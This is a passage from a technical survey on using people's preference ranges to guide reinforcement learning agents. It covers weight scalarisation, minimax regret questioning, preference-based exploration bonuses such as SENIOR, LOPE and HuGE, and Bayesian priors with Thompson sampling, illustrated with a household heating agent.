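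Rownak and colleagues proved that rescaling each goal separately before adding them distorts the weights, which can change what a range means. In the heating example, suppose the program divides each goal by its typical variation, and comfort varies three times as much as savings. A weight of 0.6 on comfort then acts like 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.4), or 1/3, and a weight of 0.8 acts like 4/7. B or C is best in this new range, although A is best throughout the householder's original range of 0.6 to 0.8. Adding the weighted goals first and then rescaling the total avoids this distortion.

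Adding the goals' scores too early can also make them cancel out. If an action turns out 2 points better than expected for comfort and 2 points worse for savings, equal weights give a total of zero, and the agent learns nothing from it. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this cancellation as one of two reasons why shared policies often miss parts of the front. The other is that the network may learn nearly the same behaviour for every weight.

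### Agents that do not follow the weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether agents follow their weights in three video games: Tetris, Snake and a battle-arena game between two teams. They trained 30 agents per method in each game, selected the best and ran it with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. A program set all the weights. For each goal, they calculated the rank correlation between its weight and the agent's score on it. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brought a higher score, and −1 means it always brought a lower one.

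| Game | Goal with the highest correlation | Second goal | Goal with the lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos, 0.87 | Dropping pieces, 0.73 | Rotating pieces, 0.70 |
| Snake | Death, 0.96 | Food, −0.16 | Corpses, −0.66 |
| Battle arena | Experience, 0.74 | Death, 0.52 | Towers, 0.06 |

In Tetris, the agent also adapted when the weights changed in the middle of a game. But in Snake, giving the corpse goal a higher range would have lowered the score on that goal, perhaps because the reward was badly designed. Moving the range for towers would have made almost no difference.

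The usual measures of quality did not reveal these failures. An ordinary agent that received no weights had a higher hypervolume than the agent that received them, both in Snake (1.17 against 1.02) and in the battle arena (1.33 against 0.37). A designer who relied on hypervolume would have chosen an agent that the user could not steer.

A trained policy can score the same at both ends of the user's range without being faulty. Policy A is best throughout the range from 0.6 to 0.8, so a perfect agent would behave the same way at both ends. A test that checks whether the scores differ therefore also needs weights from well outside the range.

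### Preference-controllable reinforcement learning

A weight of 0.6 on a goal can mean that the goal matters more, or that the person wants about 60% of the results to come from it. A weighted sum uses only the first meaning. Suppose a fisherman can spend the day getting 10 pieces of wood, 10 fish or any mix that totals 10. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, a day of gathering wood scores 6 and an evenly divided day scores 5. The best policy is to gather only wood, as it is for every weight on wood above 0.5.

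In *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed a framework to make results match a user's preference more closely. It trains one policy that takes the preference as an input and aims for results in the matching region of the Pareto front. They replaced the weighted sum with multi-objective optimisation methods, including a new one that adds a term for staying close to the preference, and analysed the new method's convergence. In tests with up to six goals, they report significantly better control than existing methods and more varied, more useful policies.

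According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, Yang and colleagues measured control by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the weights with that of the resulting scores. It requires no human judgement, but it does not show which goal received too much. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), scores of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both give a similarity of 0.86. Because it combines all goals into a single figure, it can also hide a goal that the agent ignores.

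A follow-up with some of the same authors gives a fuller picture of how such a method can work. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, apply the idea to language models but first test it on a simulated fisherman who can fish or gather wood. Their program maximises

c₁(p · J) − c₂ max(E − φ, 0)

where p is the list of weights, J the agent's performance on each goal and E the average squared difference between the rewards and the weights. The program ignores any difference up to φ. It recalculates c₁ and c₂, which add up to 1, during training to find updates that improve both parts. If the weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the rewards are (0.9, 0.3), E is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. With φ at 0.01, the penalty before multiplying by c₂ is 0.04. Rewards of (0.65, 0.35) give an E of 0.0025 and no penalty.

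The tolerance φ therefore creates a small range around the stated preference, but the designer, not the user, sets its width. In the fishing task, where programs supplied the preferences, one model trained this way followed the different preferences closely. He and colleagues also trained ordinary agents on weighted sums, with nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and one goal dominated those agents' results.

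The penalty also applies to results that are too good, which is a drawback. Rewards of (0.8, 0.6) are higher than (0.6, 0.4) on both goals but give an E of 0.04, well above the tolerance. The first part of the formula still favours higher rewards, so the outcome depends on the balance between c₁ and c₂. The comparison also makes sense only if the rewards and the weights are on similar scales.

### Choosing the policy with the smallest worst regret

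A user may want a single policy for the whole range, without choosing a weight later. Minimax regret is one rule for picking it. A policy's regret at a given weight is how far its score falls below the best score any policy could achieve at that weight. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret over the range is smallest. With weighted sums, the largest regret always occurs at one end of the range, so the program needs to check only the ends. For a range of 0.4 to 0.8, the three heating policies compare as follows.

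| Policy | Regret at 0.4 | Regret at 0.8 | Largest regret | Lowest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Minimax regret picks A. Maximin, a more cautious rule, picks B, the policy with the highest guaranteed score. If the householder is willing to alternate, using A four days in seven and B on the other three lowers the largest regret to about 0.69.

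Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this rule to a more general problem. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. In their version, the user gives an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. The policy they look for is the one that achieves

MMR = min over f, max over r, max over g of (r · g − r · f)

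Here f lists how often the chosen policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less, and r is any set of rewards within the bounds. The product r · f is the policy's total discounted reward. An imagined opponent picks the rewards r and a rival policy g to make the difference r · g − r · f as large as possible. If the final value is 1.2, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 1.2 for any true rewards within the bounds.

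### Questions that shrink the range

If the largest regret is too high, the program can ask the user for more information. Regan and Boutilier used yes-or-no questions such as "Is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves the interval. In the heating example, the program would ask whether comfort deserves a weight of at least 0.6. If the user says yes, A is best throughout the remaining range and the largest regret is zero. If the answer is no, B is the safest choice, with a largest regret of 0.2.

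With many intervals, the program must also choose which one to ask about. The simpler rule picks the widest. Regan and Boutilier's "current solution" rule multiplies each interval's width by how often the chosen policy or the opponent's policy takes the corresponding action, and picks the interval with the largest product. An interval 10 points wide for an action with a frequency of 0.01 counts as 0.1, while one 2 points wide with a frequency of 3 counts as 6.

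They tested both rules on 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and five actions, so 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, the program found a policy it could prove to be optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When the questioning ended, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width on average. The widest-interval rule cut the width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Most of the precision it gained was about rewards that did not affect the choice of policy.

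A second test involved sharing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the program asked about only 12% of the combinations.

A program can also ask a person to compare two policies directly. In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016) first compute a set of policies that could be best for some user, then search that set separately for each person. Before asking anything, their program checks whether one policy beats another for all the remaining weights. With a range of 0.4 to 0.8, B always beats C, so the program never asks about that pair. To choose among the other pairs, it draws 1,000 random weights from those that remain and picks the pair for which the numbers of weights favoring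 each policy are closest to equal. Here that pair is A and B, and one answer settles the choice because it places the person's weight above or below 4/7.

In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the questions were answered by a program with access to the true rewards, not by people, so every answer was correct. A person would make mistakes, and with this method a single wrong answer permanently removes the true value from the interval, whereas Active-MoSH treats each stated bound as uncertain. Regan and Boutilier also gave their method a full model of how each action changes the state, so it had nothing to explore. Their results show how few questions a user may need to answer, but not how much trial and error the method would save a learning agent.

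## Rewarding exploration of preferred behaviour without forbidding the rest

A person's preferences can also guide an agent's exploration without forbidding any behaviour. The designer can add a small reward for behaviour the person favours, start more training episodes in chosen situations, or bias the policy towards favoured behaviour. With this soft guidance, a heating agent with a preferred range of 19 to 21 °C tries 22 °C less often, whereas a hard action mask would prevent it from trying 22 °C at all.

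Most of these methods infer the favoured region from people's comparisons, or from the moments when an operator takes control of a robot, and few ask for a range. A stated range could often replace this inference, because the rest of the method needs only a measure of how strongly the person favours each situation.

### From a learned score to a preferred region

A preference range would fit into an early method by Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023). *Controlled Diversity with Preference* trained agents to learn a variety of skills, such as running at different speeds, without a set task. The method used comparisons between pairs of attempts to learn a score between 0 and 1 for each state, and counted a state as preferred if its score was at least a threshold β. Apart from a term that kept the skills distinct, the reward for visiting a state was its score minus the natural logarithm of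 how densely the agent had already visited it. A state with a score of 0.9 earned 3.2 at a density of 0.1, but only 1.1 at a density of 0.8.

To use a stated range, a designer would replace the test "score at least β" with one such as "speed between 2 and 4 metres a second". The experiments also hint that a narrow region can make the skills less varied. On a version of the HalfCheetah robot, with a program set to favour running backwards, the skills varied most in speed when β was 0.5. At 0.3, the agent learned skills that covered only short distances, which are easier to learn. At 0.9, its skills covered long distances, but at similar speeds.

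### How SENIOR calculates its bonus

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, apply the same idea to robot arms. Their agent learns a reward function from comparisons between short clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, and adds a bonus for going to places that are both preferred and unfamiliar:

1. From the comparison data, the program estimates the density of preferred states around each position of the robot's hand.
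2. From a sample of the robot's own experience, it estimates the density of visited states around the same position.
3. It divides the first density by the second and rescales the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. It multiplies the rescaled figure by a weight and adds it to the learned reward.

Suppose two positions both have a preferred density of 0.4. The robot has rarely visited the first (visited density 0.1) and has often visited the second (0.8). The ratios of preferred to visited density are 0.4/0.1 = 4 and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the ratios in the sample run from 0 to 5, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.1, so the first position attracts the robot eight times as strongly. As the robot visits the first position more, its ratio falls and the attraction weakens. An unfamiliar position with a preferred density of 0.02 and a visited density of 0.1 has a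 ratio of only 0.2, so it attracts the robot less than either of the other two, even though the robot has rarely visited it.

The rescaling makes every bonus depend on the most extreme position in the sample. If one position had a ratio of 50, the two bonuses would shrink to 0.08 and 0.01.

The weight at step t is β₀(1 − ρ)^t. Ni and colleagues set β₀ to 0.1, tried three values of ρ and reported the best results. With ρ at 0.001, the weight halves about every 690 steps. The learned reward lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus is small by comparison even at the start.

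### Putting a stated range into the formula

A designer with a range could use it to set the preferred density directly. Suppose the user of the heating agent wants 19 to 21 °C. The designer spreads 90% of the preferred density evenly over those three settings and the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven, which gives 0.30 for each setting inside the range and about 0.014 for each outside.

If the agent has used all ten settings equally, each has a visited density of 0.1. The ratio of preferred to visited density is then 3 inside the range and 0.14 outside, so the agent moves inside. If it later spends 96% of its time there, the ratio falls to about 0.94 inside and rises to 2.5 outside, which makes the outside settings more attractive. The ratios are equal when the agent's visits match the preferred density.

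An agent that followed only this bonus, with no decay, would therefore spend about one hour in 70 at 22 °C. It would need 1,400 hours, or 58 days, to try that setting 20 times, whereas the unrestricted baseline in the earlier example tried every setting that often in 200 hours. The 10% that the designer leaves outside the range determines how long the agent takes to discover that the user was wrong, so choosing that figure is close to stating a prior belief about the range.

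A range would also save the person some work at the start. SENIOR's agents needed 250 to 1,000 comparisons per task, which would take about 12 to 83 minutes at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured. But a range does not rank the behaviours inside it, so the agent would still need a reward from another source.

### SENIOR's results on robot arms

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a window or unlocking a door. They added it to two existing algorithms that learn from comparisons, PEBBLE and MRN, and ran each version five times per task. A program made all the comparisons using the simulator's reward.

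They also compared it with a bonus that Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) designed in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their program trains three reward models on the same comparisons and gives a bonus wherever the models' predictions disagree. For example, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 produce a bonus, but three predictions of 0.5 do not. The models disagree most about behaviour that people have rarely judged, so the bonus favours that behaviour. In Liang and colleagues' own tests, it improved learning more than three standard bonuses for unfamiliar states did.

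| Underlying algorithm | Exploration bonus | Average success after 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | None | 48% | 53% |
| PEBBLE | Disagreement between reward models | 56% | 60% |
| PEBBLE | SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | None | 50% | 54% |
| MRN | Disagreement between reward models | 59% | 70% |
| MRN | SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

Both SENIOR versions did better halfway through training than any of the other methods did at the end. The advantage varied by task. With PEBBLE, SENIOR succeeded at pressing a handle 94% of the time, against 58% for the disagreement bonus, but at opening a window only 68% of the time, against 60%. Plots of where the robot had been help explain the difference. On the door-lock task, SENIOR's robot was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps, while the robot with the disagreement bonus showed no clear focus there.

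The bonus explains only part of SENIOR's improvement, because SENIOR also changes which clips the program compares. It picks pairs in which the robot moves a lot and in clearly different directions, which makes them easier to judge. When Ni and colleagues removed either part, the agent still did better than plain MRN, and it learned fastest with both. Choosing better clips helped most on the door lock, and the bonus worked well on the handle.

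They then retrained the policies in simulations modelled on a real workspace and ran the best one from each method on a real UR5 robot arm, 20 times per task. The MRN version of SENIOR opened a door in 85% of attempts and a box in 90%. The best of the other methods reached 55% on each.

### Learning from the best attempts so far

A bonus provides little guidance if the agent almost never does anything a person would prefer. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LOPE, a method for tasks where the reward arrives only at the end. LOPE keeps the eight attempts that the person ranks highest and replaces them as better ones appear. Each update first changes the policy to earn more of the environment's reward, then moves it towards the places that the eight attempts visited. Both steps limit how far the policy can change.

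To measure how far an attempt is from a preferred one, the program uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

Here x and x′ are states from the agent's attempt, y and y′ are states from the preferred one, and k is close to 1 for similar states and close to 0 for very different ones. If each attempt stayed in a single state, the distance would be 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for identical states and almost 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for very different ones. The distance uses the positions in the preferred attempts, so the agent can follow their route before it has received any reward.

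In the 2024 version of their paper, which they revised in November 2025, Wang and colleagues tested LOPE on a grid of 26 by 36 squares, where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. Only the treasure earned a reward, which was 200 points. Over ten runs, LOPE learned faster and succeeded more often than six other methods, including PEBBLE and two methods designed to improve exploration. The agent never found the treasure without LOPE's second step, and when it used only that step, it found the treasure but learned slowly.

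LOPE also did best on a maze for a four-legged robot, where PEBBLE never earned a reward. LOPE learned faster than the other methods on versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper (a one-legged robot) that gave a reward only once the robot passed a certain distance.

The rankings contained a lot of information about the solution because they followed waypoints that the researchers had set: the key, the door and the entrance to the treasure room on the grid, and two corners and the goal in the maze. A person who did not know the way could not have given such useful advice. Ranking also takes many comparisons. The person has to compare each new attempt with all eight stored ones, so a batch of ten needs 80 comparisons, although the person has to rank fewer attempts under LOPE as training continues.

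Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy, assuming that the preferred attempts beat the current policy by at least Δ per step. The gain in their formula is Δ/(1 − γ), and two losses have (1 − γ)² as their denominator. When γ is 0.99, Δ is multiplied by 100 and the numerators of the losses by about 10,000, so the formula guarantees an improvement only when those numerators are tiny. The assumption also fails once the agent is as good as the preferred attempts. If nobody supplies better ones, the second step may then hold the agent back.

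### Practising near a broken limit

Soft guidance can also send an agent back to situations it handled badly. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024; extended journal version 2026), Marzari, Liu and colleagues start some training episodes in situations where the agent previously broke a stated preference. One preference was a speed limit for a running robot, a range with only an upper end. The others were to avoid overloading a power grid and to avoid collisions.

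When the agent breaks the preference, the program takes the state just before that moment and builds a small interval around each of its measurements, such as 0.03 to 0.08 for a distance sensor. Together, these intervals form an area. If every interval is close to the matching one in a stored area, the program merges the two areas. For example, 0.03 to 0.08 and 0.05 to 0.10 become 0.03 to 0.10. Each new episode starts in one of the stored areas with probability ε, which falls during training, and otherwise starts in the usual way. This ε is unrelated to the one in epsilon-greedy exploration.

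The agent can still break the speed limit, but loses some reward when it does. Marzari and colleagues also combined the restarts with Lagrangian versions of two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. A Lagrangian method raises the penalty while the agent breaks the limit too often and lowers it when the agent complies. The table shows the share of training steps on which agents violated their constraint.

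| Task | PPO | PPO with restarts | TRPO | TRPO with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 57% | 4% | 51% | 25% |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Power grid, overloads | 44% | 59% | 58% | 79% |
| Robot navigation, collisions | 46% | 44% | 64% | 56% |

The restarts nearly eliminated speeding in three of the four comparisons and halved it in the other. On the power grid, they increased violations because more episodes began when the grid was already unstable. The agents that practised in those conditions still learned to manage the grid, while the agents without restarts did not manage it efficiently. In navigation, the restarts slightly reduced collisions and improved performance.

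These figures come from 50 runs per method, far more than in most studies of this kind. The method is limited in practice because it needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state. A heating agent in a real house cannot return to last Tuesday's indoor temperature and weather to try again.

### Varying a person's influence by situation

Real robots cannot start from an arbitrary state either, but an operator can step in. In *OHP-RL* (May 2026), Mo, Li and colleagues trained a Franka robot arm while a person watched and took over with a hand controller when necessary. Each takeover gives the program two actions for the same state, the person's and the one the robot was about to take. The program treats the person's action as preferred and nudges the policy towards it and away from the robot's.

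A "gate" between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the nudge in each state. To calculate the gate's target, the program estimates the future reward of the person's action and of the action the current policy would choose, subtracts the second from the first and converts the difference x into 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The target is 0.88 if the person's action is better by 2 and 0.12 if it is worse by 2. In states from the robot's own unassisted experience, the program pushes the gate towards 0, so the person's advice has little effect in situations it did not cover.

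When the two actions are equally good, the target is 0.5, so the person keeps considerable influence even after the robot has caught up. That influence drops close to zero only where the robot's action looks much better.

Mo and colleagues compared their method with five others that also learn from takeovers. The robot had to press a bell from above, push a ball to a target and move a sandbag, and it received a reward only for success. The table shows how often each trained policy succeeded without help.

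| Method | Use of the operator's corrections | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates them and ignores the reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Learns values from them and ignores the reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the training data | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| PVP, modified | Uses them to adjust its value estimates | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SILRI | Combines imitation with the reward | 100% | 46% | 66% |
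| OHP-RL | Nudges the policy through the gate | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL was clearly best at pushing the ball, but its lead over SILRI on the sandbag is too small to mean much. On the bell task, fixing the gate at 0.5 reduced success from 100% to 76%. The gate also averaged close to 0.5 in the full method, so the benefit came from varying it. The learned gate was highest near the bell, where approaching from the side could tip it over. Removing the environment's reward from the policy update reduced success to 34%.

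A second version of the sandbag task is closer to a preference interval. The operator usually moved the robot near a good path to the goal, but in this version only moved it away from unsafe areas. These corrections show where the robot is allowed to be but not how to finish the task. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and SILRI's from 66% to 30%. SILRI's rate probably fell further because SILRI imitates the corrections, and imitating a move to safety does little to teach the robot to lift a sandbag.

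### Separating exploration from the goal

People's advice often contains mistakes, and the harm depends on how the program uses it. Suppose the heating agent's true reward is 0.6 at 20 °C and 0.8 at 22 °C, but mistaken advice favours 20 °C. If the program adds 0.3 to the reward at 20 °C, that setting appears to be worth 0.9 and the agent settles on it permanently. If the program uses the advice only to choose what to try, the agent might try 20 °C 180 times and 22 °C 20 times. Its average rewards would still be close to 0.6 and 0.8, so it would choose 22 °C after wasting time on extra trials at 20 °C.

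*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents HuGE, a method built around this separation. A person sees two situations that the robot has reached and says which is closer to the goal. From these answers, the program learns to estimate each situation's distance d from the goal. It then picks an earlier situation, favouring those with a small d, and sends the robot back there to explore at random. The probability of picking a situation is proportional to e^(−αd), where α sets how strongly the estimates affect the choice.

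The policy learns from the resulting data without using the person's answers. If the robot was trying to reach the far room but ended up at a door, the program relabels the attempt as a successful trip to the door. Over time the robot learns to reach every place it has visited, and the answers influence only which places it visits.

With α at 1 and two situations at estimated distances of 1 and 3, the program picks the first 88% of the time and the second 12%. If the answers were wrong and the second is better, the robot still returns to it about once in eight attempts. With α at 5, it would return only about once in 22,000 attempts, which has almost the same effect as a ban.

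Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, using a program in place of the person and four runs per method. They compared it with a method that learns a reward from comparisons and trains the policy to maximise it. In a building with four rooms, robots trained with HuGE finished an average distance of 0.02 from the goal, and those trained with the learned reward finished 0.48 away. A third method, which returned to rarely visited places and was tested only in this building, finished 0.13 away. In block stacking, the average distances were 0.0 for HuGE and 6.5 for the learned reward.

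Torne and colleagues then added random errors to the distances behind the simulated answers. In one case the errors had a size of 1, while the robot started only about 1.6 from the goal. The program identified three promising areas, only one of which contained the goal. The robot learned to reach all three, so it still succeeded, but more slowly. They argue that an agent trained to maximise the same faulty estimates would get stuck in one of the wrong areas, but they tested the effect of noise only on their own method.

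HuGE also worked with real people. For a simulated kitchen task, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers. The robot learned better from their answers than from the program's.

Mistakes in the advice did more damage when the advice also shaped the goal. LOPE performed worse when 10 to 30% of attempts were labelled wrongly. Ni and colleagues tested a version of SENIOR without the bonus, and its success rate fell sharply when 10% of the answers were wrong. SENIOR uses the comparisons for both a bonus that fades and a learned reward that does not, so errors still affect learning when the bonus is removed. The studies used different tasks and kinds of error, so their results do not show how much of the difference comes from keeping the advice separate from the goal.

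The separation requires another measure of success. In HuGE, the designer specifies the goal, and the heating agent has a reward for comfort and energy use. If a person's preferences are the only information about what is good, the program has to use them as the goal too. Random errors partly cancel out as answers accumulate, but a preferred range that is two degrees too low pushes every trial in the same direction.

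### Whether a fading bonus can trap an agent

A bonus that fades to nothing leaves the final goal unchanged. If 22 °C is the best setting without the bonus, it will be the best setting once the bonus has gone. But the agent can still get stuck on a worse setting, because it chooses using estimates that depend on what it tried while the bonus was strong. Most agents also explore less as they learn, so the bonus may fade only after they have largely stopped trying new things.

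Suppose the heating agent makes a random choice with a probability that starts at 1 and falls by 1% an hour. In total it makes about 100 random choices. If it spreads them evenly over the ten settings, it tries 22 °C about ten times. Now suppose that guidance redirects a share of these choices to the range of 19 to 21 °C, starting with all of them. The number of random tries at 22 °C depends on how quickly that share falls:

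| Guidance | Expected random tries at 22 °C |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Share falls by 1% an hour | 5 |
| Share falls by 0.1% an hour | 0.9 |

In the last case, the agent has about a 40% chance of never picking 22 °C at random. The bonus eventually disappears, but by then the agent has almost stopped exploring. A fading bonus is therefore safe only if the agent keeps exploring widely after the bonus has weakened.

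SENIOR has an additional risk because it learns its reward from comparisons between clips of the robot's own experience. If the bonus keeps the robot near one area, most comparisons will be about that area, and the learned reward will be unreliable elsewhere. Dividing by the visited density partly counteracts this, since the bonus shrinks wherever the robot spends its time. But a place that appears in no preferred clip has a preferred density near zero, so it gets almost no bonus however unfamiliar it is.

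Ni and colleagues' results do not show whether this happens. Their simulated teacher preferred whichever clip earned more of the true reward, so the preferred region generally led towards the best policy. Testing for the trap would require a teacher that initially favours the wrong region.

Marzari and colleagues' results come closer to such a test. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, all the Lagrangian agents kept to the speed limit by the end of training, but those without restarts earned more reward. Marzari and colleagues suggest that breaking the limit during training let these agents explore more and learn better ways of running. If so, the agents with restarts had too little experience above the limit to find a better running style within it. This would be a mild version of a blocked path, since nothing prevented them from speeding.

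## Treating the range as a belief that evidence can change

A preference interval can also serve as a belief about which actions are likely to be good. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to what each action might be worth, and revises those probabilities after every reward. If a householder asks for 19 to 21 °C, the designer can choose a prior under which other settings are probably poor. This belief weakens only when the agent's own experience contradicts it, whereas a fading bonus for preferred behaviour weakens on a schedule, whether or not the person was right.

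### Zero probability and low probability

Suppose the heating agent's reward is 1 for an hour in which the householder is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The agent considers two possible satisfaction rates at 22 °C, 30% and 80%. By Bayes' rule, each satisfied hour at 22 °C multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and each unsatisfied hour multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If the true rate is 80%, ten hours typically include eight satisfied and two unsatisfied hours, which together multiply the odds by about 209.

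| Starting probability that 22 °C satisfies 80% of the time | After 10 typical hours at 22 °C | After 20 typical hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 68% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 98% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the starting probability from 1% to 0.1% means the agent needs a few more hours at 22 °C to correct the error, but lowering it to zero makes the error permanent, because zero multiplied by 209 is still zero. A prior that gives no probability to good results outside the range can therefore exclude the optimum, just as an action mask can. With any probability above zero, the agent can recover, but only if it spends the necessary hours at 22 °C.

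### How much evidence a wrong belief needs

Two possible values are too few for a real thermostat. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard prior, the beta distribution, that covers every value from 0 to 1. The agent starts as if it had already seen some successes and failures. After each real trial, it adds one to the matching count, and its estimate is the number of successes divided by the total.

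Suppose the designer, trusting the householder's range, starts 22 °C with 6 imaginary successes and 14 imaginary failures. The estimate is then 0.3, with the weight of 20 trials. The true value is 0.8. The best rival, 20 °C, is worth 0.6, and the agent already knows this from long use. After n real trials at 22 °C, the estimate is on average

(6 + 0.8n)/(20 + n)

which reaches 0.6 when n is 30. The agent therefore needs more than 30 trials to change its mind. In general, it needs more than w(b − m)/(v − b) trials, where w is the weight of the prior, m its estimate, b the value of the rival and v the true value. If 22 °C were worth only 0.65, the agent would need more than 120 trials.

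A greedy agent never makes the first of these trials, because 0.3 is less than 0.6 and it learns nothing about 22 °C by using 20 °C. Kaelbling's interval estimation would not try 22 °C either, because the upper end of that setting's 95% interval is about 0.51, which is below 0.6.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, leads the agent to run such trials occasionally. Each hour, the agent randomly draws a value for each setting from its current beliefs and uses the setting with the highest draw. It then updates its belief about that setting. The chance of choosing a setting equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best.

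Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions. The agent has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and has tried the third only a few times, with an estimated success rate of 0.4. Thompson sampling picks the action with 600 successes about 82% of the time and the barely tested one about 18% of the time. Unlike epsilon-greedy, it almost never picks the action with 400 successes, because that action is very unlikely to be the best.

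The heating agent tries 22 °C when a draw from its beliefs about that setting exceeds 0.6. The table shows how the chance of trying 22 °C rises if 80% of the trials succeed.

| Trials at 22 °C so far | Successes | Estimated value | Chance of trying 22 °C in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.40 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.47 | 7.1% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.55 | 27% |
| 30 | 24 | 0.60 | 51% |

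At this steady rate of success, the 30 trials take roughly six weeks, and the agent waits nearly two weeks on average for the first. But if the first trial fails, the chance drops to 0.16% and the agent waits another 26 days on average for the second.

This is slow, but the householder loses little if the range was right. If 22 °C is worth 0.3, the agent spends about 13 hours there in 180 days and loses about 4 points of reward out of roughly 2,600. If 22 °C is worth 0.8 and the trials go as in the table, the agent earns over 600 points more in the same period than one that never leaves the range.

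These figures depend on the prior's weight as well as its estimate. With the same estimate of 0.3 but a weight of only 5 trials, the agent first tries 22 °C after about 13 hours on average and needs only 8 typical trials to overturn the prior. A designer who turns a person's range into a prior therefore has to decide how many trials the range should count as.

### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

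*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward may never correct a false belief, even if it gives the truth some probability. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealised agent that gives every computable environment a probability above zero. For any computable policy, they constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow the policy because it believes that any departure will probably bring zero reward forever.

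While the agent follows the policy, the environment that punishes departures produces the same observations as the ordinary one, so the agent's belief in the punishment never changes. In one version of the construction, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that belief is 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure of the punishment, so it values a departure at most at about 0.09. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

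A heating agent could hold a similar belief if its designer encoded "stay between 19 and 21 °C" as a strong expectation that any other temperature will be disastrous. Leike and Hutter note that an extra exploration component or optimism about untried actions can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adapting methods such as Thompson sampling for a harder case, in which the agent treats its own departure from a policy as evidence that its environment is bad.

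Thompson sampling would stop the agent in the example from always avoiding the action it expects to be punished for, because about 9% of the draws would be of the harmless environment. But if the punishment were real, the agent would discover it by incurring it. A lower limit that stops pipes from freezing should therefore remain a hard limit, while the agent can safely treat a range that reflects the householder's guess about comfort as a belief.

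### What a wrong prior costs

Theorists measure the cost of a prior by regret, here the total shortfall from always taking the best action. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how regret depends on p, the prior probability of the truth, in a problem with two actions and two candidate models. Over T steps, the regret is at most proportional to

- √(T/p) when p is low
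- √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

They also found problems in which Thompson sampling loses this much, apart from constant factors. Lowering p from 50% to 0.5% makes the worst-case loss ten times as large, and raising it from 99% to 99.99% makes it ten times smaller. The guarantee disappears as p approaches zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than T over T steps, and √(T/p) is larger than T until the run has lasted 1/p steps, so an agent that gives the truth a probability of 0.1% may have no useful guarantee for about the first thousand steps.

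Liu and Li's proof uses the fact that although p, the probability the agent assigns to the truth, changes with each update, the average of 1/p across many runs stays the same. Suppose p starts at 0.5, so 1/p is 2. If the agent becomes nearly certain of the truth in 90% of runs, 1/p is about 1 in those runs. In the remaining 10%, it must average about 11, which corresponds to a probability of around 9%. In those runs, the agent may explore the best action too little to recover quickly. Liu and Li suggest that Thompson sampling may need extra exploration, but they leave open whether a version with more exploration could still benefit fully from a good prior.

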